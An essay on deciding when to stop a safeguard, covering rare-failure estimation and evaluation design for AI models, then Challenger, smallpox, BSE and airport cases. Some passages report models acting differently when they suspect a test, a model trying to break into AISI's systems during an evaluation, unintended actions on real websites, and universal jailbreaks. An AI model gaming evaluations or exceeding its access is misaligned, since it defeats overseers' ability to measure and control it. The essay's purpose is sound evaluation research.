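A forecast can be dangerously low when a rare kind of query behaves differently from the rest. Suppose 0.15 percent of queries use an attack that nearly always works. A test of 100 queries has an 86 percent chance of missing the attack, while a deployment of 2,000 has a 95 percent chance of including it. If the test misses it, the ten highest scores all come from ordinary queries, and a line fitted through them doesn't account for the attack. In one of Schwarzer and Niekum's illustrations, a model has to keep a password secret. The forecast works out to a 35 percent chance that the worst prompt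 makes the model reveal the password, but the true figure was 93 percent.

Schwarzer and Niekum change the model instead of the forecast, training it further until its failures follow the forecast line. This training alone often made models more predictable by making them worse. In the password illustration, the retrained model's predicted failure rate on its worst prompt was 97.8 percent, and the true rate was 98.3 percent. They therefore ran two experiments in which they blocked any training step that would raise a query's risk of failure.

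In the password experiment, most prompts used ordinary tricks and a few used attacks that a computer had optimised against the model. The training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, while ordinary safety training reduced it by a factor of less than 20. Both made leaks extremely unlikely, but ordinary safety training changed the model's other behaviour over 100 times as much. In the other experiment, a simulated agent crossed a small grid to reach a goal, and about 0.15 percent of the layouts had dense traps. The training improved the agent's worst result by a factor of 3.5. It improved the forecasts about as much as ordinary training did, and twice as much when both sets of forecasts received a simple statistical correction.

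The models were small, and the training data included the rare danger. The final test used new passwords, but the attacks came from the same method as those in training. A developer can't prepare a model this way for a kind of attack that nobody has thought of.

### Estimating a rate without seeing the failure

Testers can also make failures more common in the test and then correct for the higher rate, which statisticians call importance sampling. Suppose 1 in 10 million inputs makes a model fail. If testers can choose inputs so that the failing ones turn up 100,000 times as often, 1 in 100 test inputs will cause a failure. Counting each failure as 1/100,000 of a failure then gives the right rate on average, and takes thousands of trials instead of tens of millions.

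Testers can sample failure-prone inputs more heavily only if they know roughly where failures occur. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) found that failures on maths problems built from templates were spread evenly across names and drinks but concentrated at a few values of certain numbers. If the chosen inputs rarely include some of the failures, the few such failures that turn up carry enormous weights in the estimate, which can then swing wildly or collapse (*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, 2026).

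The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research group, has looked for methods that don't need to find any failures. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared one such method with importance sampling on three tiny language models. They asked how often a random input would make a particular word or word fragment the model's top choice. They chose cases with rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, measured those rates with 4.3 billion random inputs, and then allowed each method only 65,536 runs.

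The alternative method uses the model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. It splits the activations from each run into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. Testers can then combine the first part from any run with the second part from any other, so 65,536 runs provide 4.3 billion combinations. If a failure requires an unusual value in each part, and each value occurs once in 30,000 runs, the estimated rate is about 1 in 900 million, even if the two values never occurred in the same run.

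Both methods beat plain sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* acknowledges that its approach had not outperformed importance sampling, but argues that finding a failing input may sometimes be impossible. Wu and Hilton give the example of SHA-256, a function that scrambles its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate because the function's outputs behave like random numbers.

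Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates using the true rates, which nobody would know in practice. Without that adjustment, importance sampling often estimates exactly zero for the rarest events because it finds no failing input. A short record with no failures gives testers the same misleading zero. The activation method avoids zeros but overestimates, especially for the rarest events, because uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other.

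Parulekar and Liu's method works in stages. At each stage, it simulates activations, keeps those closest to a failure and makes varied copies of them for the next. If one in ten passes each of eight stages, the estimated rate is 1 in 100 million. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method was more accurate than the older activation method for two of the three models and nearly tied for the third. The older method scored better when underestimates counted much more, because its estimates were too high. For decisions about a safeguard, it seems better to use the more accurate estimate and account separately for the consequences of each kind of error, since nobody knows how large the older method's overestimate is.

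These experiments are far from the failures that worry developers, which usually involve long answers or a series of actions. Other research deals with whole answers. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) presents a practical procedure for generating rare outputs and estimating their probability. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that repeatedly shifts sampling effort to the unfinished answers that seem most likely to end in a failure. On safety-related tasks with small and large models, this method gave more reliable estimates than plain sampling for the same effort. *Iterative Unalignment* estimates the failure rate for only one fixed prompt, so a developer who uses it still has to know which prompts people will send.

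### A precise score is not a low failure rate

Most evaluations of AI models measure a score, such as the share of exam questions a model answers correctly, and repeat each question several times. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, released optstop, a tool for ending such evaluations early. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes the tool's two stopping rules. The first ends testing when the credible interval, the range that contains the true score with 97 percent posterior probability, is narrower than a chosen width. The second ends testing when the interval has almost stopped shrinking. Both rules can be applied to single questions and groups of questions.

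Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, covering low, medium and high performance on each of three types of score. Every evaluation ran to the end, which usually meant asking 200 questions ten times each, while the tool recorded when it would have stopped. With a chosen width of 0.05, it would have skipped between 57 and 97 percent of the trials. Stopping early would have changed the score by 0.006 on average and by 0.022 at most, on a scale from 0 to 1.

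AISI's *Optimal stopping* warns that stopping early is most dangerous when a model rarely succeeds, because a single success can be what the test is meant to find, as when testing whether a model can break into a secure network. If the estimated success rate is below 1 percent, the tool therefore multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the chosen width. With a chosen width of 0.05, the interval must then be narrower than 0.01.

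This safeguard never activated in the nine settings, because even the weakest model succeeded about 5 percent of the time. Pilditch tested it on simulated data with a success rate of 0.65 percent. Without the safeguard, the tool stopped after 120 trials and estimated the rate at 2.7 percent, about four times the true rate. With it, the tool ran for 910 trials and estimated 0.8 percent. But this test used a threshold of 10 percent for applying the safeguard, instead of the default 1 percent. An early estimate of 2.7 percent is above the default threshold, so at that setting the tool might have stopped just as early.

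The safeguard also doesn't apply to success rates near 100 percent. If a test counts safe answers as successes, a model that gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 times will score 99.9 percent and won't trigger the safeguard. Testers looking for dangerous answers should count those as the successes. Even then, the tool's model for pass-or-fail scores can't represent a success rate below 0.25 percent on any question. At a billion queries a day, that rate would mean 2.5 million dangerous answers daily.

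These limits are reasonable for a tool that measures scores, but they show why a precise score doesn't by itself give assurance about a rare failure. With a flat prior, 68 trials without a success are enough to make the interval narrower than 0.05, and 348 are enough for 0.01. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take 3.5 million trials without a success. A rule that stops testing once the interval is narrow enough therefore stops soonest when no trial has succeeded, which is when assurance about a rare failure takes the most testing.

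### When the model, its users or its attackers change

A company can collect data from a billion queries in a day, so exposure is much easier to accumulate than at the industrial site. But the model may change within months. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, AISI's testers once needed only minutes to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules. With the next generation of models they needed several hours, about 40 times as long. A change that large makes the older model's record a poor guide to the newer one, and a later model could be easier to jailbreak. AISI also found that protection varied between companies, and its testers got around the safeguards of every system they tried.

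Suppose the company with the monitor has a very long clean record and is 95 percent sure that its new version is no worse than the old one. If the new version is worse, it might fail once in 1,000 queries, so its expected failure rate could be as high as 1 in 20,000, however long the old record is. That would be 50,000 dangerous answers a day, 500 times the monitor's break-even rate. The company should keep the monitor at least until the new version has a record of its own.

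New users can change the failure rate even if the model stays the same. A year of questions about cooking and homework is weak evidence about how the model will behave when it can send emails and run programs.

Attackers are a harder problem because they don't choose queries at random. If 1 in 100 million queries gets a dangerous answer, a billion ordinary queries a day produce about ten dangerous answers. If someone publishes a query that works, 100,000 people can use it the next day. Jones and colleagues' forecast for the worst query is more useful here than an average failure rate, but they studied attackers who did not adapt to the model.

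### A model that suspects a test

A test that finds no failures is also weak evidence of a low failure rate if the model can tell that it is being tested. In 2026 both AISI and Anthropic reported that recent models often suspected they were in an evaluation, and Anthropic warned that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave the same way in real use, but the test alone can't show that it does.

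Passing tests is weaker evidence of a low failure rate if the model can recognise when it is being tested. Suppose a model recognises 99 percent of tests and always behaves well in them. If it passes 3,000 tests, only about 30 are evidence of how it behaves in use, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 0.1 percent to 9.5 percent. If it recognises every test, the results give no upper bound. Testers rarely know what share of tests a model recognises, and a model may recognise a test without ever mentioning it.

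The Alignment Research Center sees this as a reason to estimate very low probabilities. A model that only pretends to be safe will probably sometimes mistake a test for real use. Such mistakes may be too rare for testers to find, but a harmless model would hardly ever take a complex catastrophic action by accident, so a rough estimate could be enough to tell the two models apart. Nobody has yet shown that the method can do this for a large model.

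### Failures that come to light late

Anthropic also disclosed in 2026 that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, and that at least one of these was discovered only long afterwards. A record that looks clean today may therefore contain undiscovered failures.

If every failure eventually comes to light after an average delay of d, and the delays follow an exponential distribution, a record of length T is worth only

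T − d × (1 − e^(−T/d)).

If failures take an average of two months to discover, a clean record of two months counts as about 22 days, and one of six months counts as about four months. Companies that replace their models every few months may never get much of a record for any one model.

Other failures are never detected. AISI built a monitor to count how often models tried to cheat in its evaluations. It checked the monitor against cases identified by hand, but still treats the counts as lower bounds. In one case, a setup mistake had made a test of hacking ability impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems, which set off a security alert. A score of zero on that test would have been no evidence of safety, since no model could have passed. Testers can guard against this by checking that a person or another model can solve the task.

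Detection may also get worse over time. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* draws on interviews with 25 experts about what could weaken audits, monitoring and incident investigations as models take on longer tasks with less supervision. If detection weakens, recorded failures can fall while the true number stays the same or rises.

### How thinner testing delays a warning

Some evaluations track a danger that grows as models improve, such as the ability to help build a weapon. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model what happens when testing becomes thinner. They rank dangers on a scale from 0 to 10 and assume that models move up one level per time step. The detection rate k measures how thoroughly tests cover each part of the scale. If k is constant, the chance that no test has revealed that a model at level y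 is above a threshold y* is

e^(−k × (y − y*)).

The table shows four of their illustrative scenarios, with the threshold at level 5. The delay is an average over the cases where the tests eventually detect the crossing.

| Detection rate up to level 6 | Detection rate above level 6 | Chance of never detecting the crossing | Average delay (time steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | under 0.01% | 0.5 |
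| 0.5 | 0.5 | 8% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 9% | just under 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 41% | 1.27 |

Light but even testing misses the crossing about as often as thorough testing that nearly stops one level above the threshold. The average delay can be misleading because it leaves out undetected crossings. When light testing becomes even thinner above level 6, the average delay falls from 1.5 to 1.27 steps, but the chance of missing the crossing rises fivefold.

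*On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) simulates evaluators who remove tasks from their tests because of budget cuts. Bova estimates that the cost of testing a model on a task doubles when the time a person would need for the task doubles. Dropping the tasks that are more than half as long as the longest one therefore saves at least half the budget, so the simulated evaluators drop the hardest tasks first. The danger threshold is the ability to do tasks that would take a person about two weeks.

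The effect of cutting tasks depends on how evaluators turn the results into a warning. One method adds up the success rates at each level of difficulty, weighting harder levels more. Without the hardest tasks, a model's total stays low even after it has crossed the threshold, so the warning comes late or never. The other method fits a curve of success against difficulty and uses it to estimate the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. This worked well even after large cuts, because results on easier tasks help locate the curve. But Bova's simulated models follow exactly the kind of curve that the method fits. Real models may succeed on many easy tasks and still fail on hard ones for unrelated reasons, so it is safer to keep at least a few of the hardest tasks.

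### When an AI evaluation can go

A test of a dangerous ability becomes redundant once a model has passed a harder test of the same ability. If a model can already carry out a complete cyberattack, there is little reason to pay for a test of the easiest step. A test that every model still fails is worth keeping because it would reveal the next advance. Evaluators should therefore retire the easiest tests first, whereas Bova's simulated evaluators do the opposite when money is short.

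Cutting repeated runs is usually safer than cutting whole tests. If the score on a question is already precise enough for the decision it informs, another ten runs will hardly help. AISI has found that tests with fixed budgets can underestimate what newer models can do, so evaluators could use the savings to give a model more time on each hard task. For rare dangerous answers, they could use them to try new kinds of query and search for the queries most likely to produce such answers.

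A clean record justifies testing less often only if the model, its tools and its users have stayed much the same, and if testers have planted failures and found that their methods detect them. Running a full evaluation when the model changes makes more sense than running one on a fixed schedule. Between full evaluations, a company can track the highest elicitation probability among recent queries, which Jones and colleagues suggest as a live measure of how close a model is to a failure. The company should decide in advance what level would trigger a full evaluation.

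An evaluation can also lose value because it detects fewer flaws. Suppose an evaluation costs 200,000 dollars for each new version of a model, and each version has a 2 percent chance of a hidden flaw that would cost 50 million dollars. If the evaluation finds half of such flaws in time to repair them, it is worth 500,000 dollars per version. If models learn to recognise the evaluation and it finds only a tenth, it is worth 100,000 dollars, which is less than it costs. The company should then replace it and, until it has a replacement, rely more on its monitor and other safeguards, even if the old evaluation has never found a flaw.

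## How do people and institutions decide to stop in practice?

Most people who cancel a safeguard remember several quiet years and wonder why they are still paying, without calculating a posterior or a break-even rate. Psychological studies of how people judge rare events from experience suggest that people who decide this way will often stop too early.

### Learning about rare losses

Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, offered 100 students small gambles for real money. One gamble resembled the choice of whether to pay for a safeguard. Students could accept a certain loss of 3 points or take a 10 percent chance of losing 32, an average loss of 3.2 points. Half of them read these numbers. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons and could press them as often as they liked to see the results before making one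 choice that counted. Among those who read the numbers, 64 percent chose the certain loss, compared with 28 percent of those who learned from the buttons. Each figure comes from only 25 people, but the other gambles mostly showed the same pattern.

One reason is that people stopped looking early. The typical student pressed each button about seven times, which leaves a 48 percent chance of never seeing an event that has a 10 percent probability on each press. Students chose the option with a rare bad outcome 92 percent of the time when that outcome had come up less often than its true probability implied, and 50 percent of the time when it had come up at least as often as expected.

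Craig Fox and Liat Hadar objected in 2006 that this is bad luck in sampling, not a flaw in how people weigh what they see. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that people underweight rare events more than unlucky sampling can explain. The distinction matters for the industrial site because better information can correct a short record but may not correct a habit of discounting rare events. Students who had never seen the loss of 32 didn't know it existed, whereas the site's manager knows that a trigger would cost 50 million dollars. But even a manager who knows the odds may soon start to underweight them. In later experiments, people who had read a description of the options at first preferred a certain loss of 1 point to a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20, but they preferred the gamble after fewer than five rounds of feedback.

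### Near misses that look like successes

A record can also seem safer than it was because people remember narrow escapes as successes. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA staff to rate managers whose projects had turned out differently. Participants rated managers who had escaped failure by luck about as highly as those whose projects had gone well.

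How a near miss affects people's preparation depends on how they describe it to themselves. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) studied this effect as a reason people are underprepared for known hazards such as hurricanes, in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*. Someone whose house survives a storm can think of it as a disaster that didn't happen or as one that almost did, and only the second view encourages preparation. The first view seems more common. According to *Interpreting near misses*, published by the American Industrial Hygiene Association, people are much more likely to find near misses reassuring than alarming.

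### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed to keep hot gas from escaping through a joint in one of its solid-fuel boosters. The previous 24 shuttle flights had all returned safely.

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official inquiry's report, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while its engineers put it at about 1 in 100. The 24 safe flights before the first loss could hardly show which estimate was right. Such a record had a 79 percent chance of occurring if the engineers were right and was almost certain if the managers were, so it shifted the odds towards the managers by a factor of only 1.3. It was also compatible with a risk as high as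 12 percent per flight. By the end of the programme, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or one in 68.

Better evidence came from the joints themselves. Hot gas had eroded O-rings on several flights, although the design allowed for no erosion. Before one launch, officials noted that the worst erosion on an earlier flight had reached a third of the O-ring's radius, and that a ring in a test had failed only when cut to a depth of a full radius. They concluded that they had a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. That bridge has no safety factor, because the beam should not have cracked.

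The limits also moved as the damage grew. In early 1985 engineers predicted that erosion on one type of joint would not exceed 0.070 inches, and in April it reached 0.171. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, the manager of the booster project responded with a launch constraint, a formal notice that a problem must be resolved before the next flight. He then waived it six times in a row before Challenger's final flight, and nobody told his superiors that it existed. In December the contractor asked NASA to stop tracking the unsolved problem. An engineer who had requested this told the commission he did it "because I was asked to do it". Five days before the launch, someone mistakenly recorded the problem as closed.

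Feynman found the same drift in the shuttle's main engines. The original rule was to certify a part for half the time that two samples had run without failing. When turbine blades began to crack, officials set the limit at 1,375 seconds of full-power running, the time at which inspectors had found the earliest cracks. Inspectors later found cracks at 1,150 seconds. Officials then argued that a crack was not a failure unless the blade broke. No engine had ever failed by that definition, but because officials had changed what counted as a failure, the record was weak evidence that the engines were safe.

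Challenger launched in colder weather than any earlier shuttle flight. The night before, managers looked at whether cold weather damaged the seals, but they compared only the flights with damage, which had taken place in both warm and cool weather. If they had included the undamaged flights, they would have seen damage on all four flights with joints at 63 degrees Fahrenheit or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66 degrees or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300.

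NASA had also cut back on the staff who looked for such problems. It declared the shuttle operational after four test flights, then shrank or reorganised several safety offices. Four flights without a loss show only, with 95 percent confidence, that the risk of loss is below about 53 percent per flight. In 1983 managers dropped the requirement to report most problems and trends to the level above, because they thought the old rules didn't suit routine operation. The chief engineer at headquarters was responsible for safety and had a staff of 20, but only two of them worked on shuttle safety and reliability, one for a quarter of the time and the other for a tenth. The Presidential Commission called the reasoning behind the cuts faulty, because more flights meant more problems to track.

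The cutbacks alone may not have caused the accident. Many engineers and managers knew about the erosion, and some had expressed alarm about it in memos. But a safety office independent of the project could have refused the fifth or sixth waiver.

### Voters and prevention

Elected officials have less reason to keep paying for prevention if voters don't reward them for it. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending with votes in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in about 3,100 US counties. Where relief spending was $10 a person rather than $1, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points. Spending on preparedness had no detectable effect on the vote. From 1985 to 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

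Each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about 15 dollars of future damage, by one estimate, with statistical error giving a range of roughly 3 to 27 dollars. An additional dollar would probably do less good than the average one, because governments tend to choose the most urgent projects first. Even so, the estimate suggests that the government was spending too little.

Voters are less clearly to blame. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) reports two national surveys in which large majorities of Americans wanted more spending on prevention, even if it meant higher taxes or less relief, and said they would favour candidates who provided it. Ballot measures on disaster prevention also passed as often as other measures did. The paper cites research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than about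 prevention.

Both findings can be true. Healy and Malhotra measured votes, not opinions, and voters can't reward officials for a flood barrier they don't know about. Relief, by contrast, arrives while the disaster is in the news. Healy and Malhotra found that relief won votes when it was paid directly to individuals, but not when it was shared, as with clearing debris. If voters overlook prevention but don't oppose it, officials could gain by publicising what they spent on it in a quiet year and what that spending was meant to prevent.

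### Why some measures outlast their use

The same people may also keep a measure too long. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) describes the hot stove effect, named after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove once and then avoided even cold ones. People avoid something after a bad experience, so they never learn whether they were merely unlucky, whereas people who have a good experience carry on and eventually discover if they were too optimistic. This biases people against risky or unfamiliar options. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2020) shows that a similar bias arises if people merely try the disappointing option less often.

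Doing without a safeguard is risky and unfamiliar. Suppose 100 owners each dismiss the night guards at a site where burglars would come only once in 20 years on average, too rarely to justify the guards' pay. Within ten years, about 39 of the owners will have had a break-in. If each of them rehires the guards for good, the quiet years that follow will look like proof that the guards were needed. After 20 years, about 63 owners will be paying for guards again, although all 100 were right to dismiss them. The hot stove effect can also lead people to drop a safeguard too soon. An owner who tries a new alarm and gets three false alarms in the first week may remove it and never find out that the week was unusual.

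Blame adds to the bias toward continuing to pay. A manager who starts from one imaginary trigger in 20 years and stops paying after 20 years without one still faces a 20 percent chance of a trigger within the next ten. If it comes, the manager will have to explain an accident that the cancelled safeguard might have limited. The experiments on outcome bias suggest that many people will judge the manager harshly, even for following the rule perfectly. In year 25, the safeguard costs 1 million dollars and averts an expected loss of 890,000 dollars, so a manager who is still paying wastes only about 110,000 dollars that year and is unlikely to lose a job over it.

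People also come to depend on the spending. The savings from ending a security programme are spread over millions of taxpayers, while the losses fall on its employees and contractors, who therefore have reason to object. The air marshals may be an example. They fell far short of breaking even in Stewart and Mueller's 2013 analysis, yet the programme continued for more than another decade. Officials may have kept it for other reasons, such as believing that the marshals were more effective than the analysis suggested or fearing blame if they ended it.

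The evidence for stopping too late is weaker than the evidence for stopping too early. Experiments can show people ignoring a rare loss, but no similar test shows how long an unnecessary programme survives. The two errors probably affect different measures. Managers tend to cut inspection, reporting and maintenance, which few outsiders would miss, and to keep guards and checkpoints, which everyone can see.

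### Four decisions to stop

The end of routine smallpox vaccination in the United States is perhaps the best example of a good decision to stop. The country had its last outbreak in 1949. In 1968 doctors gave about 14 million smallpox vaccinations, and nine people died of complications. The disease was still spreading in parts of Africa and Asia in 1971, but the Public Health Service recommended ending routine vaccination that year because the vaccine had become more dangerous to Americans than the disease.

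The numbers support that judgement. Twenty-two years without an outbreak suggest a rate of at most one every seven years. Even at that rate, an outbreak would have had to kill about 66 people for vaccination to prevent as many deaths as it caused, assuming that ending routine vaccination would have prevented all nine deaths a year. An outbreak in Yugoslavia in 1972 killed 35. The American record came from a largely vaccinated population, so an outbreak could have grown larger as immunity faded. But doctors continued to vaccinate travellers to affected countries, and health officials could trace and vaccinate the contacts of any imported case. No case arrived, and in 1980 the World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated.

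The US government restarted limited smallpox vaccination in 2002 because it feared that terrorists might use the virus. It vaccinated soldiers and about 40,000 civilian health workers, far fewer than planned, and bought enough vaccine for the whole population. It could do this because the vaccine and the knowledge of how to make it had survived. This made the decision to end vaccination easier to reverse than a decision not to buy a spare pump before the manufacturer stops making it.

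The European Union reduced its testing for BSE, or mad cow disease, in steps. From 2001 it generally required a test on every healthy animal over 30 months old slaughtered for food. It raised the age to 48 months in 2009 and 72 months in 2011 for countries with good records, and in 2013 it allowed most member states to stop testing healthy cattle. Cases had fallen from more than 2,000 in 2001 to 18 in 2012. Regulators required evidence that the disease was declining and that the remaining tests would detect its return.

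The remaining tests covered cattle that had died on the farm, needed emergency slaughter or showed symptoms. These animals are much more likely to be infected, so each test provides more information. The EU also kept its rule that slaughterhouses remove the brain and spinal cord, and its ban on feeding animal remains to cattle, which prevented new infections. Since then, Europe has found only a handful of cases a year, mostly of a rare form that seems to arise spontaneously. Fewer tests would have lowered the total somewhat anyway, so the figures for high-risk cattle are a fairer comparison. The EU had a much easier decision than the site because it had a long series of declining counts instead of a row of zeros.

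Most passengers at US airports had to take off their shoes from 2006 until July 8, 2025, when the Department of Homeland Security ended the requirement. The rule was a response to Richard Reid, who had tried to detonate a bomb in his shoe on a flight from Paris in December 2001. The department cited better scanners and other layers of security, not an estimate of how often attackers might try again. Officers can still ask a passenger to remove shoes that set off an alarm.

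A rough calculation shows how frequent attempted attacks would have to be to justify the shoe rule. If 500 million passengers a year each lost 20 seconds, and their time was worth 40 dollars an hour, the rule would cost about 110 million dollars a year. If a successful attack cost 5 billion dollars and the rule cut the chance of success by ten percentage points, it would break even at one attempt every four or five years. Many other countries never made shoe removal a general rule, and their experience is better evidence than the American record, since a public rule may deter attackers from using shoes. The 17 months since the change provide almost no evidence, because even zero attempts in that time would be compatible with a rate of two a year.

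The fourth decision rested on new criteria rather than a quiet record. OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework listed persuasion as one of four dangers for which it planned to test its models. It rated several models as medium risk on persuasion and none as high. In April 2025 it removed persuasion from the list. Under the new criteria, a danger has to be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI said it would instead deal with persuasion through rules for its models' behaviour, limits on political use and investigations of misuse.

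If OpenAI would have released a model despite a high score, the test had no value for that decision, and the only loss from dropping it was the information it gave outsiders. But the criterion that a harm be instantaneous or irremediable has a weakness, because people have time to respond to a gradual harm only if they notice it, and they are less likely to notice it without a test. The effects of the decision are therefore hard to judge, since a lack of reported harm would be weak evidence that the danger was small.

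### Warnings that came to nothing

People also judge safeguards by the record of those who asked for them. If someone has warned of a disaster five times and none has occurred, people may be tempted to ignore the sixth warning. In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes a patient who wants to try an experimental drug. The doctor warns that 100 milligrams may not be safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The same thing happens at 250 and 500 milligrams. The patient decides that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 milligrams and dies.

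Alexander argues that warning of a possible danger is not the same as predicting that it will occur. He applies this to fears that Russia would use nuclear weapons if the United States gave Ukraine more advanced arms. He considers two theories that start out equally likely, one putting the chance of a nuclear attack at 2 percent for each new weapon and the other at zero. After three deliveries without an attack, the probability of the first theory falls only from 50 to 48.5 percent. He makes the same argument about AI. Critics mocked people who had worried about earlier models and then worried about larger ones, but a larger model could be dangerous even if the earlier ones were not.

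Alexander accepts that some warnings should lose credibility. If someone claims before every election that the winners will abolish democracy, nothing makes that outcome more likely each time, so each failed warning should count against them. Being wrong three times leaves someone with almost no credibility if they gave a 90 percent chance each time, but hardly hurts it if they gave 2 percent.

The strongest reply is that Alexander assumes a threshold exists. A doctor who is sure that some dose is lethal can explain away any number of safe doses. To avoid this, the doctor has to allow from the start that the drug may be harmless. Suppose the doctor gives that a 10 percent chance, and gives each of the next nine doublings of the dose a 10 percent chance of being the one that crosses the lethal threshold.

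| Safe doublings so far | Chance that the drug is harmless | Chance that the next doubling kills |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 20% | 20% |
| 8 | 50% | 50% |

When doses rise, each safe one should make the doctor more confident that the drug is harmless but more afraid of the next dose. The patient is right that the warnings have lost some force, but that does not make the next dose safer. If the dose stayed the same, every safe day would be reassuring. The argument is therefore a much better defense of warnings about rising exposure, such as more powerful AI models or launches in colder weather, than of warnings about a steady hazard, such as the site's triggers. With a steady hazard, every quiet year lowers the estimated risk.

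A second reply is that caution can also do harm. If the drug would cure the patient, refusing every increase could be fatal. Even a well-founded warning has to pass the one-period test, which requires a rough probability. Vague warnings are hard to refute but easy to ignore. If the doctor had put the risk at 2 percent each time, the patient could have weighed it against the benefit and later judged the doctor's record fairly.

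### Remedies

Nobody has tested these remedies in controlled trials on real safeguards, so the evidence for them comes mostly from cases like the ones above.

Setting the criterion in advance helps only if the people under pressure can't change it. NASA had a launch constraint, but the manager who had to keep the flights on schedule could waive it. A stronger rule would have required someone outside the project to decide on every waiver, and each waiver would have expired after one flight. The rule should also define what counts as a failure, or people may classify a cracked blade as a maintenance problem.

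A sunset review ends a measure on a set date unless someone renews it. This makes people less likely to keep paying out of habit, but more likely to cancel measures that have no visible results. NASA's Crew Safety Panel lapsed in 1981 partly because NASA had expected to need it only during design and flight testing, and no other group took over its work. Reviewers should therefore ask for the break-even rate, evidence of effectiveness and a list of what has changed, and should say who will do the work if the measure ends.

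Reviews can also be too frequent. One quiet year lowers the engineer's starting estimate only from 5 percent to 4.8 percent. If each review carries a 5 percent chance that a committee will cancel the safeguard for a bad reason, annual reviews have a 64 percent chance of wrongly ending it within 20 years, compared with 19 percent for reviews every five years. It makes sense to review rarely by default, but immediately if the plant, the threat or the cost changes.

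Reducing a measure in stages worked for BSE because Europe was still finding cases and could see whether they increased. For the site, a trial year with half the protection would reveal almost nothing about a trigger that comes once in 40 years. Staging can still help there, because a site that keeps a few trained people can restore the full crew sooner. Staging is also more informative where near misses are common and people report them. According to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*, NASA recorded near misses better when its leaders stressed both safety and the importance of the projects. The shuttle Columbia flew during a period of low reporting. It was lost in 2003 after foam struck it during launch, as foam had on at least seven earlier flights.

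A restart trigger is an event, chosen in advance, that would bring the measure back. For the engineer who stops after 20 quiet years, one event before year 60 that would have set off the measure should be enough, because it would raise the estimated rate of such events above the break-even rate again. The owner then has to keep a way to notice these events and a means of restarting, as the United States did with its vaccine.

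Writing down the estimated risk protects the person who decides to stop. If the board has signed a document that puts the chance of a trigger in the next ten years at 20 percent, a trigger in year three doesn't prove that someone made a mistake. The document won't eliminate outcome bias, but it gives the manager a record of what everyone knew at the time and makes it harder for the board to deny that it accepted the risk.
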